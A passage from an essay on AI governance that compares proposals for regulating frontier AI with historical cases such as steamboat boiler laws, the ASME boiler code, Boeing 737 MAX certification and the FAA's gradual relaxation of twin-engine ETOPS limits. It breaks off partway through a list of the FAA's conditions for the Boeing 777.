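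The choice therefore depends on whether the danger gives enough warning and whether the government can act on it. Winter and Bullock answer the first question well, since better testing and reporting would bring more warnings, but they are less convincing on the second. They leave broader emergency powers out of the proposal because a government could use them to punish opponents or keep itself in power. That is a serious concern, but an agency that finds a danger and cannot order anyone to stop may have to wait for legislation, and the US Congress passed only 27 bills that became law in 2023.

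They also answer the objection that regulators with more power will find reasons to use it. They reply that most of their measures gather information and that elected officials can supervise the rest. In response to people who would leave oversight to private bodies, they point out that the leading proposals for this still need a competent government office to license or supervise those bodies. Both replies are reasonable, though supervision by elected officials is limited by how well those officials understand what they are supervising.

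A decision not to regulate can be hard to reverse. In 2025 the US Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove from a budget bill a measure that, in its original form, would have stopped states from enforcing most AI laws for ten years. Winter and Bullock opposed the measure because Congress had no federal rules ready to replace the state laws and would probably have struggled to undo it later.

Someone who wants strict rules today should still support most of these proposals, because a licensing agency also needs experts and tests. The disagreement is over whether to restrict use in the meantime. Restricting use early has little advantage if the worst outcome would develop slowly, but if it could happen within days of a model's release or theft, an agency that starts investigating afterwards will be too late.

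### The Red Flag law

First rules can also fail because they restrict the wrong thing. Britain's Locomotive Act of 1865 required at least three people to operate any self-propelled vehicle on a road, with one of them walking at least 60 yards ahead carrying a red flag. It also limited speed to 4 miles an hour in the country and 2 in towns.

Parliament was thinking of steam traction engines, some of which weighed 12 to 14 tons. They frightened horses, blocked narrow roads and had already caused fatal accidents. Railway companies and the horse-carriage trade, which stood to lose business, also lobbied for tight limits.

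A walking attendant was a defensible precaution for a 14-ton engine on a road full of horses. The danger came mostly from weight, noise and poor brakes, but the Act applied to every self-propelled vehicle. When inventors began building motor cars that weighed about a ton, the law treated them like traction engines. A car limited to 4 miles an hour would have taken 15 hours to drive the 60 miles from London to Brighton without stopping.

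The rule also made it harder to gather the evidence that might have changed it. While the law kept every car at walking pace, nobody could learn on British roads how safely a light car ran at 14 miles an hour. Critics had ridiculed the restrictions since the 1870s, but it was 1896 before Parliament exempted light vehicles from the walking attendant and raised the limit to 14 miles an hour.

The Act, which many writers have blamed for Britain's late start in making cars, probably contributed to it. But practical petrol cars appeared only in the mid-1880s, so the Act had little effect on them during its first twenty years. France also had better roads. Parliament could have avoided much of the trouble by setting limits according to weight and allowing trials of faster vehicles on selected roads.

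### SB 1047 and its two thresholds

California's legislature tried in 2024 to restrict only the most powerful AI models, and had trouble defining them. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) covered a newly trained model only if its training used more than 10^26 arithmetic operations and that computing cost more than $100 million at market prices. Developers of such models would have had to write and follow a safety plan and be able to shut the models down. The full text, in AGORA's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* (2024), also required yearly outside audits and barred developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of mass casualties or similarly grave harm. Developers would have judged that risk themselves, without waiting for the state's approval. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill that September.

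As Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) explain in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, computing keeps getting cheaper, so critics feared that the threshold of 10^26 operations would eventually cover far more than the leading models. Legislators had therefore added a second threshold, a cost of $100 million, to exempt small companies.

The two thresholds roughly matched in 2024 but would soon have diverged. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, projected that the cost of training a model with 10^26 operations would fall from about $155 million in 2024 to $31 million in 2029. At that rate, such a model would have cost less than $100 million after about a year and a half, and the law would no longer have covered it. By 2029 a developer could have used about three times the original computing threshold and still been exempt.

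From 2027 a state agency could have changed the computing threshold, but the dollar threshold would have changed only with inflation. Because a model had to exceed both, the agency could not have brought cheaper models back under the law by lowering the computing threshold. Only the legislature could have brought them back. The law would probably still have covered the largest new models, because their developers kept spending more, but it would have missed models just behind them that were as powerful as those that had worried legislators in 2024.

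Winter and Bullock give the example of DeepSeek, a Chinese company whose R1 model matched some of the best systems in January 2025. The final training run for its base model reportedly cost less than $6 million. The example is a weaker criticism of the dollar threshold than they suggest, because that run used roughly 3 × 10^24 operations and would also have fallen far below the computing threshold.

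The more serious problem is that both thresholds measured what went into training a model rather than what it could do. Shortly after the veto, OpenAI released o1, which improves its answers by using more computing power on each question after training. According to Ball and Ramakrishnan, a smaller version, o1-mini, beat many leading models at mathematics and programming but would almost certainly have fallen outside the bill.

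An earlier draft also covered any model likely to perform as well as one above the computing threshold. That clause would have matched the rules more closely to the danger, but developers would have had to predict a model's performance before training it. Legislators removed it under political pressure.

Ball and Ramakrishnan would apply the rules to companies that spend more than a certain amount on AI research, whatever kind of model they build. This avoids counting computing operations for each model and covers risks such as sabotage by employees. California's 2025 law, SB 53, moved partly in this direction by keeping a computing threshold but reserving its heavier duties for large developers. According to an analysis for the California State Assembly, legislators raised the revenue cutoff for large developers from $100 million to $500 million. A small company that finds a cheap way to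 build a dangerous model would escape those duties, so the state still needs a way to detect such companies.

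## Writing the rules with the engineers who know the system

Britain's red flag rule and California's dollar threshold both went wrong because legislators misjudged how the machines would change. The engineers who build a new machine usually understand it better than legislators do, so a regulator who ignores them may write a useless rule. But most of these engineers work for the companies that sell the machine, and relying on them may lead the regulator to write a rule that suits those companies.

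Regulators will always know less about new technologies than companies do, as the legal scholar Cary Coglianese argues in *Regulatory Analysis and Decision-Making in the New Tech Era*. One response is management-based regulation, in which the law requires each company to study its own risks and write a plan for reducing them. Governments already use it for food safety, chemical accidents and offshore drilling. Regulators need less expertise under this approach, but it works only if the agency has people who can tell a good plan from a bad one.

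### Four separate jobs

The problem is easier if different people handle different parts of it. A legislature or public agency should decide how much risk is acceptable, because that is a moral and political question about other people's safety.

Engineers should have the most influence over the means of achieving a rule's goal, such as how thick a boiler plate must be. A committee of engineers from several rival companies is safer than one company's staff, since each member knows enough to notice a rule that favors a competitor. Rivals won't object to a rule that is too easy on all of them, so the committee also needs customers, insurers and independent researchers.

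Whoever checks compliance needs the same technical knowledge but shouldn't depend on the company for pay or promotion. Whoever investigates failures also needs to be independent of the regulator, because an official who approved an aircraft's design has a reason to blame the pilot for a crash. In the United States, the FAA approves aircraft and the NTSB, a separate agency, investigates crashes.

### Exploding steamboats

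The United States took more than thirty years to separate these jobs for steamboats. Invention & Technology's *The Future Of An Explosion* reports that 230 American steamboats blew up in the three decades after 1816, 185 of them on western rivers. The men who ran the engines had sometimes trained for only three months, and nobody fully understood why boilers exploded.

A panel in Philadelphia had recommended as early as 1817 that every boiler be tested and fitted with two safety valves, one of them locked so that the crew couldn't tamper with it. The state legislature ignored the panel, and Congress adopted both ideas 35 years later.

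In 1830 a boiler explosion aboard the steamboat *Helen McGregor* killed perhaps sixty people at Memphis, and Congress asked the Treasury to investigate. Treasury Secretary Samuel Ingham read in a newspaper that the Franklin Institute, a Philadelphia society of mechanics and scientists, was already studying such explosions but couldn't afford experiments, so he offered to pay for them. Alexander Dallas Bache, a scientist at the institute, listed tests that would cost about $1,500, and the government made what historians consider its first grant for scientific research.

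Engineers then had several wrong theories about why boilers exploded. Some thought that water inside a hot boiler broke down into hydrogen and oxygen, which exploded. Others thought that water pumped into an overheated boiler flashed into steam and burst it. The institute's investigators built a small glass boiler and a larger iron one, and found that the more water they added, the further the pressure fell. They also burst boilers in a quarry and found that a slow rise in pressure could be as deadly as a sudden one.

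The investigators also tested a safety device that French law required on boilers, a plug made of an alloy that would melt and release steam if the boiler got too hot. They found that steam pressure could squeeze some of the metals out of the alloy, so the rest no longer melted when it should. Bache solved this by enclosing the alloy in a tube, which let in the heat and kept out the pressure.

The institute reported in 1836 and 1837. It recommended inspections, minimum standards for equipment and crews, and penalties. Few people on the rivers heard about these recommendations because the institute published its main report only in its journal and in 500 separate copies.

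### The laws of 1838 and 1852

Congress passed its first steamboat safety law in 1838, a few months after the *Moselle* exploded near Cincinnati and killed about 150 people. The law required inspectors to make sure boilers were safe, but it didn't define "safe" or specify any particular test. Local judges appointed the inspectors and had to exclude anyone with a financial interest in making steamboats, which ruled out many of the people who understood boilers.

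The boat's owner paid the inspector $5 for each inspection, and the inspector had no other income from the job. Many inspections were careless or fraudulent. The law also treated an explosion as evidence of negligence, but few victims sued, partly because many owners were too poor to pay damages.

The 1852 law was much more specific. Every year, inspectors had to fill each boiler with water and raise the pressure to one and a half times the boiler's working pressure. A weak boiler usually leaks or cracks in this test without exploding, because compressed water stores far less energy than steam. The law also capped the working pressure at 110 pounds per square inch and required the locked safety valve and licenses for engineers and pilots. The government now paid for the inspections instead of the owner.

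Langlois, Denault and Kimenyi (1994), in *Bursting Boilers and the Federal Power Redux*, estimated how often boilers exploded on the western rivers for each mile that a passenger or crew member traveled. Averages of their yearly rates show a long decline:

| Years | Explosions per billion person-miles |
|---|---|
| 1825–29 | 44 |
| 1833–37 | 23 |
| 1839–43 | 10 |
| 1848–52 | 8 |
| 1853–57 | 2.4 |

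Travel was therefore getting safer long before Congress did anything effective. The rate roughly halved around 1838, but Langlois and colleagues found no measurable effect of the 1838 law once they allowed for the existing trend. They found a clear effect of the 1852 law. About 47 boilers exploded in the next eight years, while their projection of the earlier trend implies about 130.

Some of that difference may have other causes. Around 1850 owners were installing better water gauges, stronger boiler ends and a new pump that kept the boiler full while the boat was at a dock, where most explosions happened. By 1860 the projected rate without the law was less than twice the actual rate, so the law may mainly have sped up an improvement that would have happened anyway. Even so, it probably prevented dozens of explosions.

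Langlois and colleagues suggest that government research may have saved more people than government rules. They point out that in 1849 the Commissioner of Patents reprinted long extracts from the Franklin Institute's work in a report with a print run of 10,000. Their statistics offer little direct support for this suggestion, since they found no significant drop starting in 1850. But the rules also depended on the research, because Congress could hardly have written a good boiler law while engineers still blamed boiler explosions on hydrogen.

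*The Practical Engineers' Rebellion* (Bernhardt 2008) describes how working engineers on the rivers revolted against a patented safety device that the Treasury introduced after the 1852 law. Many of the engineers' own theories about boilers were wrong, but they knew what it was like to keep a device working in muddy water with a schedule to meet, which a committee of scientists can easily miss.

### The *Sultana* and the central inspectorate

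Detailed standards didn't help when local officials failed to enforce them. In April 1865 the steamboat *Sultana* was carrying more than 2,000 people up the Mississippi, though its legal limit was 376. Most were Union soldiers just released from Confederate prisons. At Vicksburg a mechanic had patched a damaged boiler, but a proper repair would have meant replacing whole plates and losing days. The boilers exploded at night near Memphis. More than 1,500 people died, according to *The True Harnessing of Steam*, a history by the American Society of Mechanical Engineers. Other estimates exceed 1,700.

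Nobody established the exact cause, but anyone on the dock could see the crowding. Army officers had a financial motive to overlook it, because the government paid boat owners a fare for each soldier and the owners were offering the officers kickbacks.

Congress responded in 1871 by putting the inspectors under a central office, setting uniform qualifications for them, and letting the office write its own safety rules. The law also let inspectors limit the number of passengers. The first law had set a goal and the second had specified equipment. By the third law, Congress had learned to regulate how people used the boats as well.

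### The engineers' own code

None of these laws covered boilers on land. In 1880, 170 boilers exploded in the United States and killed 259 people, according to Hartford Steam Boiler Inspection and Insurance Company records printed in 1881 in Scientific American's *Steam Boilers Are Exploding Everywhere*. ASME counts more than 2,000 explosions over the next decade. About 100,000 boilers were in service by 1890, so at least one in 500 exploded each year on average. Factory owners were also running boilers at higher pressures, about 80 pounds per square inch in 1890 compared with 30 in 1850.

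In 1905 a boiler exploded at a shoe factory in Brockton, Massachusetts, and killed 58 people. Massachusetts then adopted boiler rules, and other states began to write different ones, which was a nuisance for manufacturers who sold across state lines. In 1911 Edward Meier, who was president of the mechanical engineers' society and also ran a boiler company, proposed a single code. John Stevens, a consulting engineer who had helped write the Massachusetts rules, chaired the committee that drafted it, and the members consulted manufacturers, users and government agencies.

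Some manufacturers opposed any limit on pressure, and one in Philadelphia accused the society of trying to sabotage his company. The society published the code in 1915, as the 1914 edition. It had no legal force until states adopted it, and 49 of the 50 eventually did, at least in part. State inspectors formed a National Board to enforce it consistently. According to the Board, its founder's aim was "one code, one inspector, and one stamp."

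The work was divided well. Engineers wrote the technical rules, elected legislatures decided whether to make them law, and government or insurance inspectors checked the boilers.

It is harder to say how many lives the code saved. Explosions became much rarer over the following decades even though pressures kept rising, but steel and welding also improved, and electric motors replaced steam engines in many factories. The society calls the safety record of boilers built to the code "outstanding" but doesn't compare it with that of other boilers. The historian Eugene Ferguson (1987), in *Risk and the American Engineering Profession*, knew of only one critical history of such codes and described the others as promotional or ceremonial. The code very likely helped, but nobody has separated its effect from other causes as carefully as Langlois and colleagues did for the steamboat laws.

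### How Boeing came to certify its own aircraft

The FAA has never had enough engineers to check every part of an airliner, so it authorizes some of the manufacturers' employees to approve work on its behalf. In 2019 its acting head, Daniel Elwell, told senators that the FAA would need about 10,000 more staff and another $1.8 billion to do all the work itself. The authorized employees also know the aircraft better than anyone at the FAA could.

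The FAA used to choose these employees one by one, and they dealt directly with its engineers. A 2005 rule let the agency authorize a whole company unit instead. Under Boeing's authorization, which began in 2009, the company selected the employees and its managers supervised them. About 1,500 people at Boeing held this authority while it was developing the 737 MAX, and an FAA office of about 45 people oversaw them.

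The FAA delegated more of the 737 MAX 8's certification to Boeing as the project went on. In *Weaknesses in FAA's Certification and Delegation Processes Hindered Its Oversight of the 737 MAX 8* (2021), the Transportation Department's inspector general reported that the FAA at first delegated 28 of 87 certification plans to the company, and that by November 2016 it had delegated 79 of 91.

Boeing changed MCAS, the software that later caused both crashes, during the same period. It had designed MCAS for a rare high-speed maneuver and let it tilt the aircraft's horizontal tail by at most 0.6 degrees. In 2016 engineers extended it to low speeds, where it could tilt the tail by 2.5 degrees each time it activated, and made it depend on a single sensor. FAA test pilots knew about the change, but the FAA engineers responsible for certification told the inspector general that they didn't, so they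 had been judging a much weaker system than the one Boeing installed.

Boeing had a strong financial reason to play down the software. If regulators had required pilots to train for the MAX in a simulator, Boeing would have owed Southwest Airlines a $1 million discount on each aircraft. Boeing's chief technical pilot asked the FAA to leave MCAS out of the pilots' manual, and the FAA agreed without knowing about the stronger version.

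The House Transportation Committee's *The Design, Development and Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020) reports that, in a 2016 company survey, 39% of the Boeing employees who worked on the FAA's behalf said they had felt undue pressure. It also describes a 2012 simulator session in which a Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond when MCAS activated by mistake, and judged that the result would have been catastrophic. The committee found no evidence that anyone at Boeing had told the FAA about this.

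The first MAX crash was in October 2018, 24 days after the president signed a law pressing the FAA to delegate more. In December, FAA analysts estimated that without a fix, the MAX fleet would have about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime, or roughly one every three years. Few regulators of rare catastrophes get such a clear warning or such a specific estimate. The FAA still let the fleet fly while Boeing worked on new software, and relied on a notice reminding pilots what to do. A second MAX crashed the following March.

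### What the reform changed

In December 2020, Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act, which kept delegation but gave the FAA more control over it. The FAA now approves each company employee who acts on its behalf and assigns its own advisers to work with them. Before delegating certain critical decisions, it must check the company's assumptions about how pilots will react. The law also requires manufacturers to disclose important safety information and bars managers from interfering with employees who do the FAA's work.

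The law created an expert panel to review Boeing, which reported in February 2024. The panel found that Boeing's reorganization of the unit had made retaliation harder, but that managers could still punish people through pay and layoff rankings. It also found that employees often disagreed with senior managers about how well the safety program was working.

A month earlier, a panel had blown off an Alaska Airlines 737 MAX in flight because Boeing's workers hadn't reinstalled four bolts. Nobody died. This was a manufacturing failure, so the rules on approving designs wouldn't have prevented it. Michael Whitaker, then head of the FAA, conceded that the agency had relied too much on auditing paperwork and too little on inspecting aircraft. The agency sent more inspectors into the factory and limited production.

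Ending delegation would be a mistake. An FAA engineer who sees a few documents a month can't replace someone who works on the flight controls every day. The MAX certification failed because the people who knew about the danger depended on Boeing for their careers and had no easy way to report it, and the FAA had too few staff to notice what they left out.

### Arrangements for AI

The same shortage is worse for AI regulators, because very few people outside the leading companies have trained a frontier model. Governments and companies have tried several ways to work around it.

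The European Commission's AI Office appointed independent experts to lead the drafting of the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI. They ran four working groups with nearly 1,000 participants from companies, universities and campaign groups, and published three drafts before the final version. They also met leading developers in separate workshops, and campaigners complained that this gave the companies too much influence.

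The code is a voluntary way to meet binding duties in the AI Act. A company that signs can use the code to show that it complies, and one that refuses, as Meta did, must show it some other way. The Commission can fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide turnover. The safety chapter calls for outside evaluators in many cases, though a developer may go without them if it has looked for qualified ones and found none. That exception is realistic today, but it gives developers little reason to help a market for evaluators grow.

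Public institutes in Britain and the United States test models before release. Taxpayers fund them, so they have no customers to please. But they work by agreement with developers and have no general power to stop a release.

Several American states have turned to private auditors. California's SB 813, as introduced in 2025, proposed that the state license private bodies to write safety standards and certify developers who met them. Certified developers would gain a defense against some lawsuits. If developers can choose between certifiers, however, an easy certifier may attract the most customers, and the state would have to be willing to revoke that certifier's license. AB 1405, another California bill from 2025, would make auditors register with the state and give the public a way to report their misconduct. Illinois's SB 315 requires developers to be audited.

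The newest proposal is to embed third-party evaluators in AI companies. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, committed the company to accepting them in his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026). According to the news agency ANI, Sam Altman then pledged that OpenAI would do the same. Later that month, President Trump and six technology companies signed a White House accord that calls for internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee. The Associated Press described the accord as an agreement by the companies to "self-police," and it has no legal force.

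| Arrangement | Who writes the rules | Who checks | Who pays for checks | What is binding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU code of practice | Independent experts, after consultation | AI Office and outside evaluators | The public and developers | The AI Act, but not the code |
| Government institutes | Institutes design the tests | The institutes | The public | Only what the developer agrees to |
| SB 813, as introduced | Licensed private bodies | The same bodies | Developers | Nothing unless a developer joins |
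| AB 1405 | The state, for auditors only | The state, helped by public complaints | Auditors and the state | Registration and conduct rules, if enacted |
| Illinois SB 315 | The legislature | Auditors | Developers | The duty to undergo an audit |
| Embedded evaluators | Developers | Outsiders inside the company | Depends on the contract | The contract |
| White House accord | The White House and companies | Outside auditors | Developers | Nothing |

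Embedded evaluators could be the most useful of these, because they might see a problem while engineers can still fix it. An auditor who arrives once a year mostly sees documents, the weakness Whitaker described at the FAA. The best precedent is the resident inspector at an American nuclear plant, who works on site but is employed by the Nuclear Regulatory Commission. The terms of an evaluator's contract matter more than being on site, because an AI evaluator whom the developer can dismiss, and who may not tell anyone outside about a danger, would be closer to Boeing's representatives than to a resident inspector.

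### Starting with principles

With few experts and little settled practice to draw on, a legislature may not know what a detailed rule should say. *From Principles to Rules*, a paper from the Centre for the Governance of AI, recommends starting with broad principles, such as requiring AI systems to be safe and secure. Over time, regulators would replace some of these with specific rules, such as requiring tests for dangerous capabilities that follow a set procedure.

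Specific rules are easier to enforce and make it clear to companies what they must do, but the rules go out of date quickly and encourage companies to follow the wording rather than the purpose. Principles adapt better, but they create more work for the regulator and leave everyone less certain about what is required. The paper favors starting with principles because people understand the risks poorly, many safety practices are new, and developers are in the best position to improve them.

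Making a rule more specific is different from making it looser. "The spillway must be forty meters wide" is more specific than "the dam must be safe," but either could be stricter in practice. The boiler laws became both more specific and stricter. A regulator could also make an AI rule more specific as testing improves while relaxing it for systems that turn out to be harmless.

The 1838 steamboat law is an obvious warning, since it consisted largely of a principle and achieved nothing measurable. The paper recommends that regulators closely watch how developers apply the principles and urgently build up their own expertise, neither of which the inspectors of 1838 could do. This makes the proposal much more demanding than it first appears, because a government that passes the principles but puts off hiring the staff will repeat the failure of 1838.

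Companies have taken a similar path on their own. Karnofsky (2024), in *Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency*, compares their early safety commitments to the first version of a software product, which a company releases with known gaps and then improves. A mature science of AI risk could take decades to develop, and trying imperfect commitments may be the fastest way to learn. Karnofsky would judge companies less by the rigor of their first version than by how often they revise it and whether they resolve the open questions they list.

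That is a reasonable way to develop a method, but a company that can revise its own promises can also weaken them. Karnofsky notes that Anthropic tried out its policy and then changed it to gain flexibility. An outsider may find it hard to tell whether a company made such a change because it learned something or because the old policy was inconvenient. Karnofsky also discloses being married to Anthropic's president and having a financial interest in both Anthropic and OpenAI.

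Governments can't revise laws this easily, because every amendment reopens the political fight. Karnofsky suggests laws that require certain features, such as outside audits, and leave the details to companies. Another suggestion is to create expert institutes with limited powers, which legislators could extend if the institutes earned people's trust.

Rules written this way can grow very long. The boiler code went from 114 small pages to more than 16,000 large ones by 2001, with over 800 volunteers working on it at a time. Many of those pages record something engineers learned from a failure, but together they are a heavy burden for a new company that wants to build a boiler. The established companies whose employees help write the code have little reason to object to that burden.

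### Recognizing capture

Regulatory capture happens when a regulator comes to serve the industry it oversees. It rarely requires bribery. Officials who talk mostly to one company's engineers tend to adopt their view of what is practical, and some hope to work there later.

Industry support for a rule proves very little about whether the rule serves the public. Western steamboat owners asked the government to pay inspectors, and the change made inspections more honest. Owners also persuaded Congress to drop the rule that treated an explosion as evidence of negligence. Removing that rule mainly protected the owners. The largest meatpackers came to support federal inspection in 1906 because it restored their customers' confidence, and they got taxpayers to pay for it. Regulators can look for capture by asking who gains from each provision, and whether the rule would still make sense if they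 didn't.

Other signs are easier to see from outside. Managers may overrule their own specialists after a company complains. The House committee found that FAA managers did this over the MAX's rudder cables. Specialists thought fragments from a broken engine could cut the cables, much as fragments had disabled the DC-10 over Iowa. An agency may also judge its staff by how quickly they grant approvals, or never penalize its largest companies.

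*AI-relevant regulatory precedents* (Anderson-Samways, Delaney and colleagues, 2024) compared American agencies by the share of staff with doctorates and by their large fines against leading companies. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission ranked in the 88th percentile for expertise but only the 48th for enforcement. The lower enforcement rank could mean that the commission is too lenient, that reactor owners obey the rules, or that few of them are among the large listed companies the study counted. Low fines alone don't show which explanation is right, but they are a reason to look more closely.

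There is good experimental evidence that changing how auditors are chosen, paid and checked can make their reports more truthful. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan, 2013) describes a trial with several hundred factories in the Indian state of Gujarat. Normally each factory chose and paid its own pollution auditor. For a random group of factories, the researchers assigned the auditors, paid them from a common fund and had some readings rechecked. These auditors were about 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met the pollution limit, and the factories polluted less.

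AI regulators could copy this almost directly by collecting a fee from every developer and assigning the auditors. Rechecking the audits would be harder, because judging a model's dangers is less straightforward than taking a reading from a smokestack. A second team could at least repeat a sample of the first team's tests.

Auditors and employees also need a protected way to report a danger directly to the government. When specialists object to an approval, publishing their objection with a written answer makes it harder for managers to overrule them quietly. Reactor regulators have long had an outside advisory committee that reviews their work in this way.

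Independence rules can be too strict, as judges learned in 1838 when they had to find boiler inspectors with no stake in steamboats. If a government refuses to hire anyone who has worked for an AI company, it will exclude most people who understand frontier models. It would probably do better to hire them, pay them well, make them sell their shares and keep them away from decisions about their former employers. A waiting period before they can return to the industry would also help, though the best candidates won't apply if it is too long.

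## Loosening a rule in steps as evidence accumulates

If one engine of a twin-engine airliner stops over the ocean, the pilots must reach an airport before the other one stops too. American rules therefore kept these aircraft within 60 minutes of an airport at single-engine speed. Since 1977 the FAA has relaxed that limit several times, and twin-engine airliners now cross every ocean, so far without the disaster the limit guarded against. Before most of these steps, the FAA wrote down what evidence it wanted, which makes the case unusually easy to learn from.

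### From 60 minutes to 180

The 60-minute limit dates from 1953, when airliners had piston engines that failed often. A modern jet covers roughly 450 miles in an hour on one engine, so twin-engine jets had to detour toward Greenland and Iceland when crossing the North Atlantic and could not cross much of the Pacific. The limit did not apply to aircraft with three or four engines. As jet engines improved, airlines pressed for an exception, because a twin burns less fuel and has fewer engines to maintain.

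In the preamble to its rule on long flights, the FAA (2007) describes how it then raised the limit in steps. It allowed 75 minutes in the Caribbean in 1977. In June 1985 it published guidance under which airlines could qualify for 120 minutes, enough for flights from the United States to Europe. In December 1988 it raised the maximum to 180 minutes, which opened most of the world. People in aviation call these flights ETOPS, originally short for extended-range operations with two-engine airplanes.

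Later steps were smaller or applied only in certain places. In 2000 the FAA allowed 207 minutes over the North Pacific, but only for flights where weather or airport conditions ruled out the usual 180. The 2007 rule added a 240-minute category and let qualified twin-engine planes fly any distance from an airport in certain parts of the world.

The 60-minute limit still applied to any airline or aircraft that had not qualified for a longer one, so the FAA could relax the rule for proven engines while keeping it for new ones.

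### What manufacturers and airlines had to show

The FAA approved the aircraft and the airline separately. It assessed each combination of airframe and engine, and normally wanted at least 250,000 engine-hours of service before approving one. A fleet of 35 twin-engine aircraft, each flying ten hours a day, would reach that in about a year.

The main measure was how often engines shut down in flight. For 120-minute approval, the rate had to be no higher than about 0.05 per 1,000 engine-hours, or one shutdown in 20,000 hours. If it was above 0.02, the manufacturer also had to list repairs and design changes that would bring it down to 0.02. For 180-minute approval, the engines had to have achieved 0.02 in service, and the aircraft needed a year of flying under 120-minute approval.

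The airline normally needed a year's experience with the aircraft before flying at 120 minutes, and another year at 120 before moving to 180. It also had to make at least one trial flight. Other equipment had to last through a long diversion. For example, the aircraft needed three independent electrical generators, and its system for suppressing cargo fires had to work for the longest permitted diversion plus 15 minutes.

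At a rate of 0.02 per 1,000 hours, engines shut down about five times in 250,000 hours. The FAA could therefore examine why each failure happened instead of drawing conclusions from a clean record. But five is a small number, and by the usual 95% standard it is compatible with a true rate as high as about 0.042.

After approval, the FAA tracked each engine type's worldwide shutdown rate, averaged over the latest 12 months. If the rate rose above the target, the agency asked the manufacturers what they were doing about it. It could then order repairs or withdraw the aircraft's approval for long flights.

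Withdrawal of approval was never automatic, and airlines lobbied to keep it that way. The FAA gives the example of an airline with ten twin-engine aircraft, flying about 73,000 engine-hours a year in total. One shutdown puts the airline's rate at 0.014 per 1,000 engine-hours, above a limit of 0.01, and keeps it there for a year. Even if its engines' underlying rate were exactly at the limit, the airline would have at least one shutdown in about half of all years. The FAA therefore promised not to revoke an airline's approval for a high rate alone. It would first look for a common cause or a fault in the airline's program, and could then shorten the permitted diversion or end the approval.

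That is a sensible answer to the problem of small numbers, but it depends on the FAA acting once it finds a fault. After the first 737 MAX crash, the agency had a clear estimate of the danger and still let the fleet keep flying.

### Why a longer limit could carry less risk

The FAA used a model of relative risk to justify 180 minutes. A simplified calculation shows why flying farther from an airport could be safer than the earlier stage. Let λ be the chance that an engine shuts down in an hour, and T the length of the diversion in hours. In any hour of flight, the chance that one of the two engines stops is about 2λ. The chance that the other stops during the diversion is about λT. If the failures are independent, the chance of losing both is

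P = 2λ²T

Doubling the diversion time doubles the risk, but halving the shutdown rate cuts it to a quarter.

| Shutdowns per 1,000 engine-hours | Longest diversion | Chance of losing both engines, per flight hour | Compared with 120 minutes at 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 60 minutes | 1 in 200 million | 50% |
| 0.05 | 120 minutes | 1 in 100 million | 100% |
| 0.02 | 180 minutes | 1 in 420 million | 24% |
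| 0.01 | 180 minutes | 1 in 1.7 billion | 6% |
| 0.01 | 600 minutes | 1 in 500 million | 20% |

An aircraft at 180 minutes with a rate of 0.02 thus carries about a quarter of the risk of one at 120 minutes with a rate of 0.05, and half the risk of one that keeps to the old 60-minute limit with that same higher rate. The old rule limited distance but required no particular shutdown rate, so the relaxed rule was stricter in this respect.

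The comparisons are more reliable than the absolute numbers. The formula treats every hour as if the aircraft were at its farthest point from an airport, and it uses an average rate for the whole flight, although shutdowns are most common near the start. According to data the FAA cites in the Federal Register (2003), the rate during takeoff is 6 to 16 times the average. But the remaining engine has to work harder during a diversion. Errors in the rate have a large effect on the result because the formula squares it. If the true rate were 0.042 when the record suggested 0.02, the risk at 180 minutes would be more than four times as high, or about the same as at 120 minutes with a rate of 0.05.

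American and European regulators disagreed about what to require for diversions longer than 180 minutes. The Europeans wanted the permitted shutdown rate to fall gradually, from 0.014 for a three-hour diversion to 0.01 for a ten-hour one. The FAA chose 0.01 for any distance, because it thought independent failures would then be so rare that other dangers mattered more. By the simplified formula, a ten-hour diversion at 0.01 is slightly safer than a three-hour one at 0.02, which supports the FAA's choice if the failures are independent.

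### The same mistake on every engine

Mechanics can make engine failures dependent by repeating a mistake on every engine, and an extra engine doesn't protect against that. In May 1983, an Eastern Air Lines jet with three engines left Miami for Nassau after mechanics had replaced a part in each engine's oil system without fitting the rubber seals. Oil leaked from all three engines. The crew shut one down and turned back, and then the other two stopped. The pilots restarted the first engine in time to land, and everyone survived.

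The FAA counted ten cases since 1982 in which maintenance errors had caused more than one engine to fail. Even if such errors are rare, they can make losing both engines much more likely. At a rate of 0.02 shutdowns per 1,000 engine hours, one of an aircraft's two engines shuts down about once in 25,000 flight hours. If one shutdown in 1,000 comes from a mistake that also stops the other engine, the aircraft will lose both engines this way about once in 25 million hours, 17 times as often as the formula gives for independent failures at 180 minutes. Shared mistakes are the greater danger unless they cause fewer than about one shutdown in 17,000.

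Better engines reduce the risk from shared mistakes less than the risk from independent failures. If the shutdown rate halves and the proportion caused by shared mistakes stays the same, the risk of losing both engines to a shared mistake falls by half, while the risk of losing them to independent failures falls to a quarter. The shutdown rate is also a poor way to detect shared mistakes. A fleet of 100 twin-engine aircraft, each flying ten hours a day, could have seven shutdowns in a year and stay below the limit of 0.01 per 1,000 engine hours, even if two of the seven happened on the same aircraft an hour apart.

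The FAA responded by requiring airlines to avoid scheduling the same job on both engines, or on other paired systems that long flights depend on, during one maintenance visit. If they can't avoid it, they must follow procedures to catch a repeated error. Several airlines and their trade association objected that existing inspections were enough, but the FAA replied that those inspections did not cover every important system.

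A shorter distance limit would not always have helped. In August 2001 a twin-engine Air Transat jet leaked fuel over the Atlantic after mechanics had fitted a mismatched part to one engine. The crew didn't recognize the leak and sent fuel from the other side to the leaking side until both engines stopped. The aircraft glided for about 19 minutes to the Azores and landed with no deaths. If both engines stop for good, an aircraft can reach neither an airport 60 minutes away nor one three hours away. The 2007 rule therefore called for a warning while enough fuel remains to reach an airport, though it exempted existing twin-engine types approved for up to 180 minutes.

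### Replacing service with tests on the Boeing 777

Boeing wanted airlines to fly its new 777 on long ocean routes from the start, without first collecting 250,000 engine-hours. In 1994 the FAA agreed to accept five things together in place of that experience:

1. Engineers had to design the aircraft to remove likely causes of engine shutdowns and diversions.
2. Boeing had to review problems on its earlier aircraft and show how it had prevented them on the 777.
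3. One engine of each type had to run through 3,000 simulated flights on the ground, and an aircraft with each type had to make 1,000 flights.
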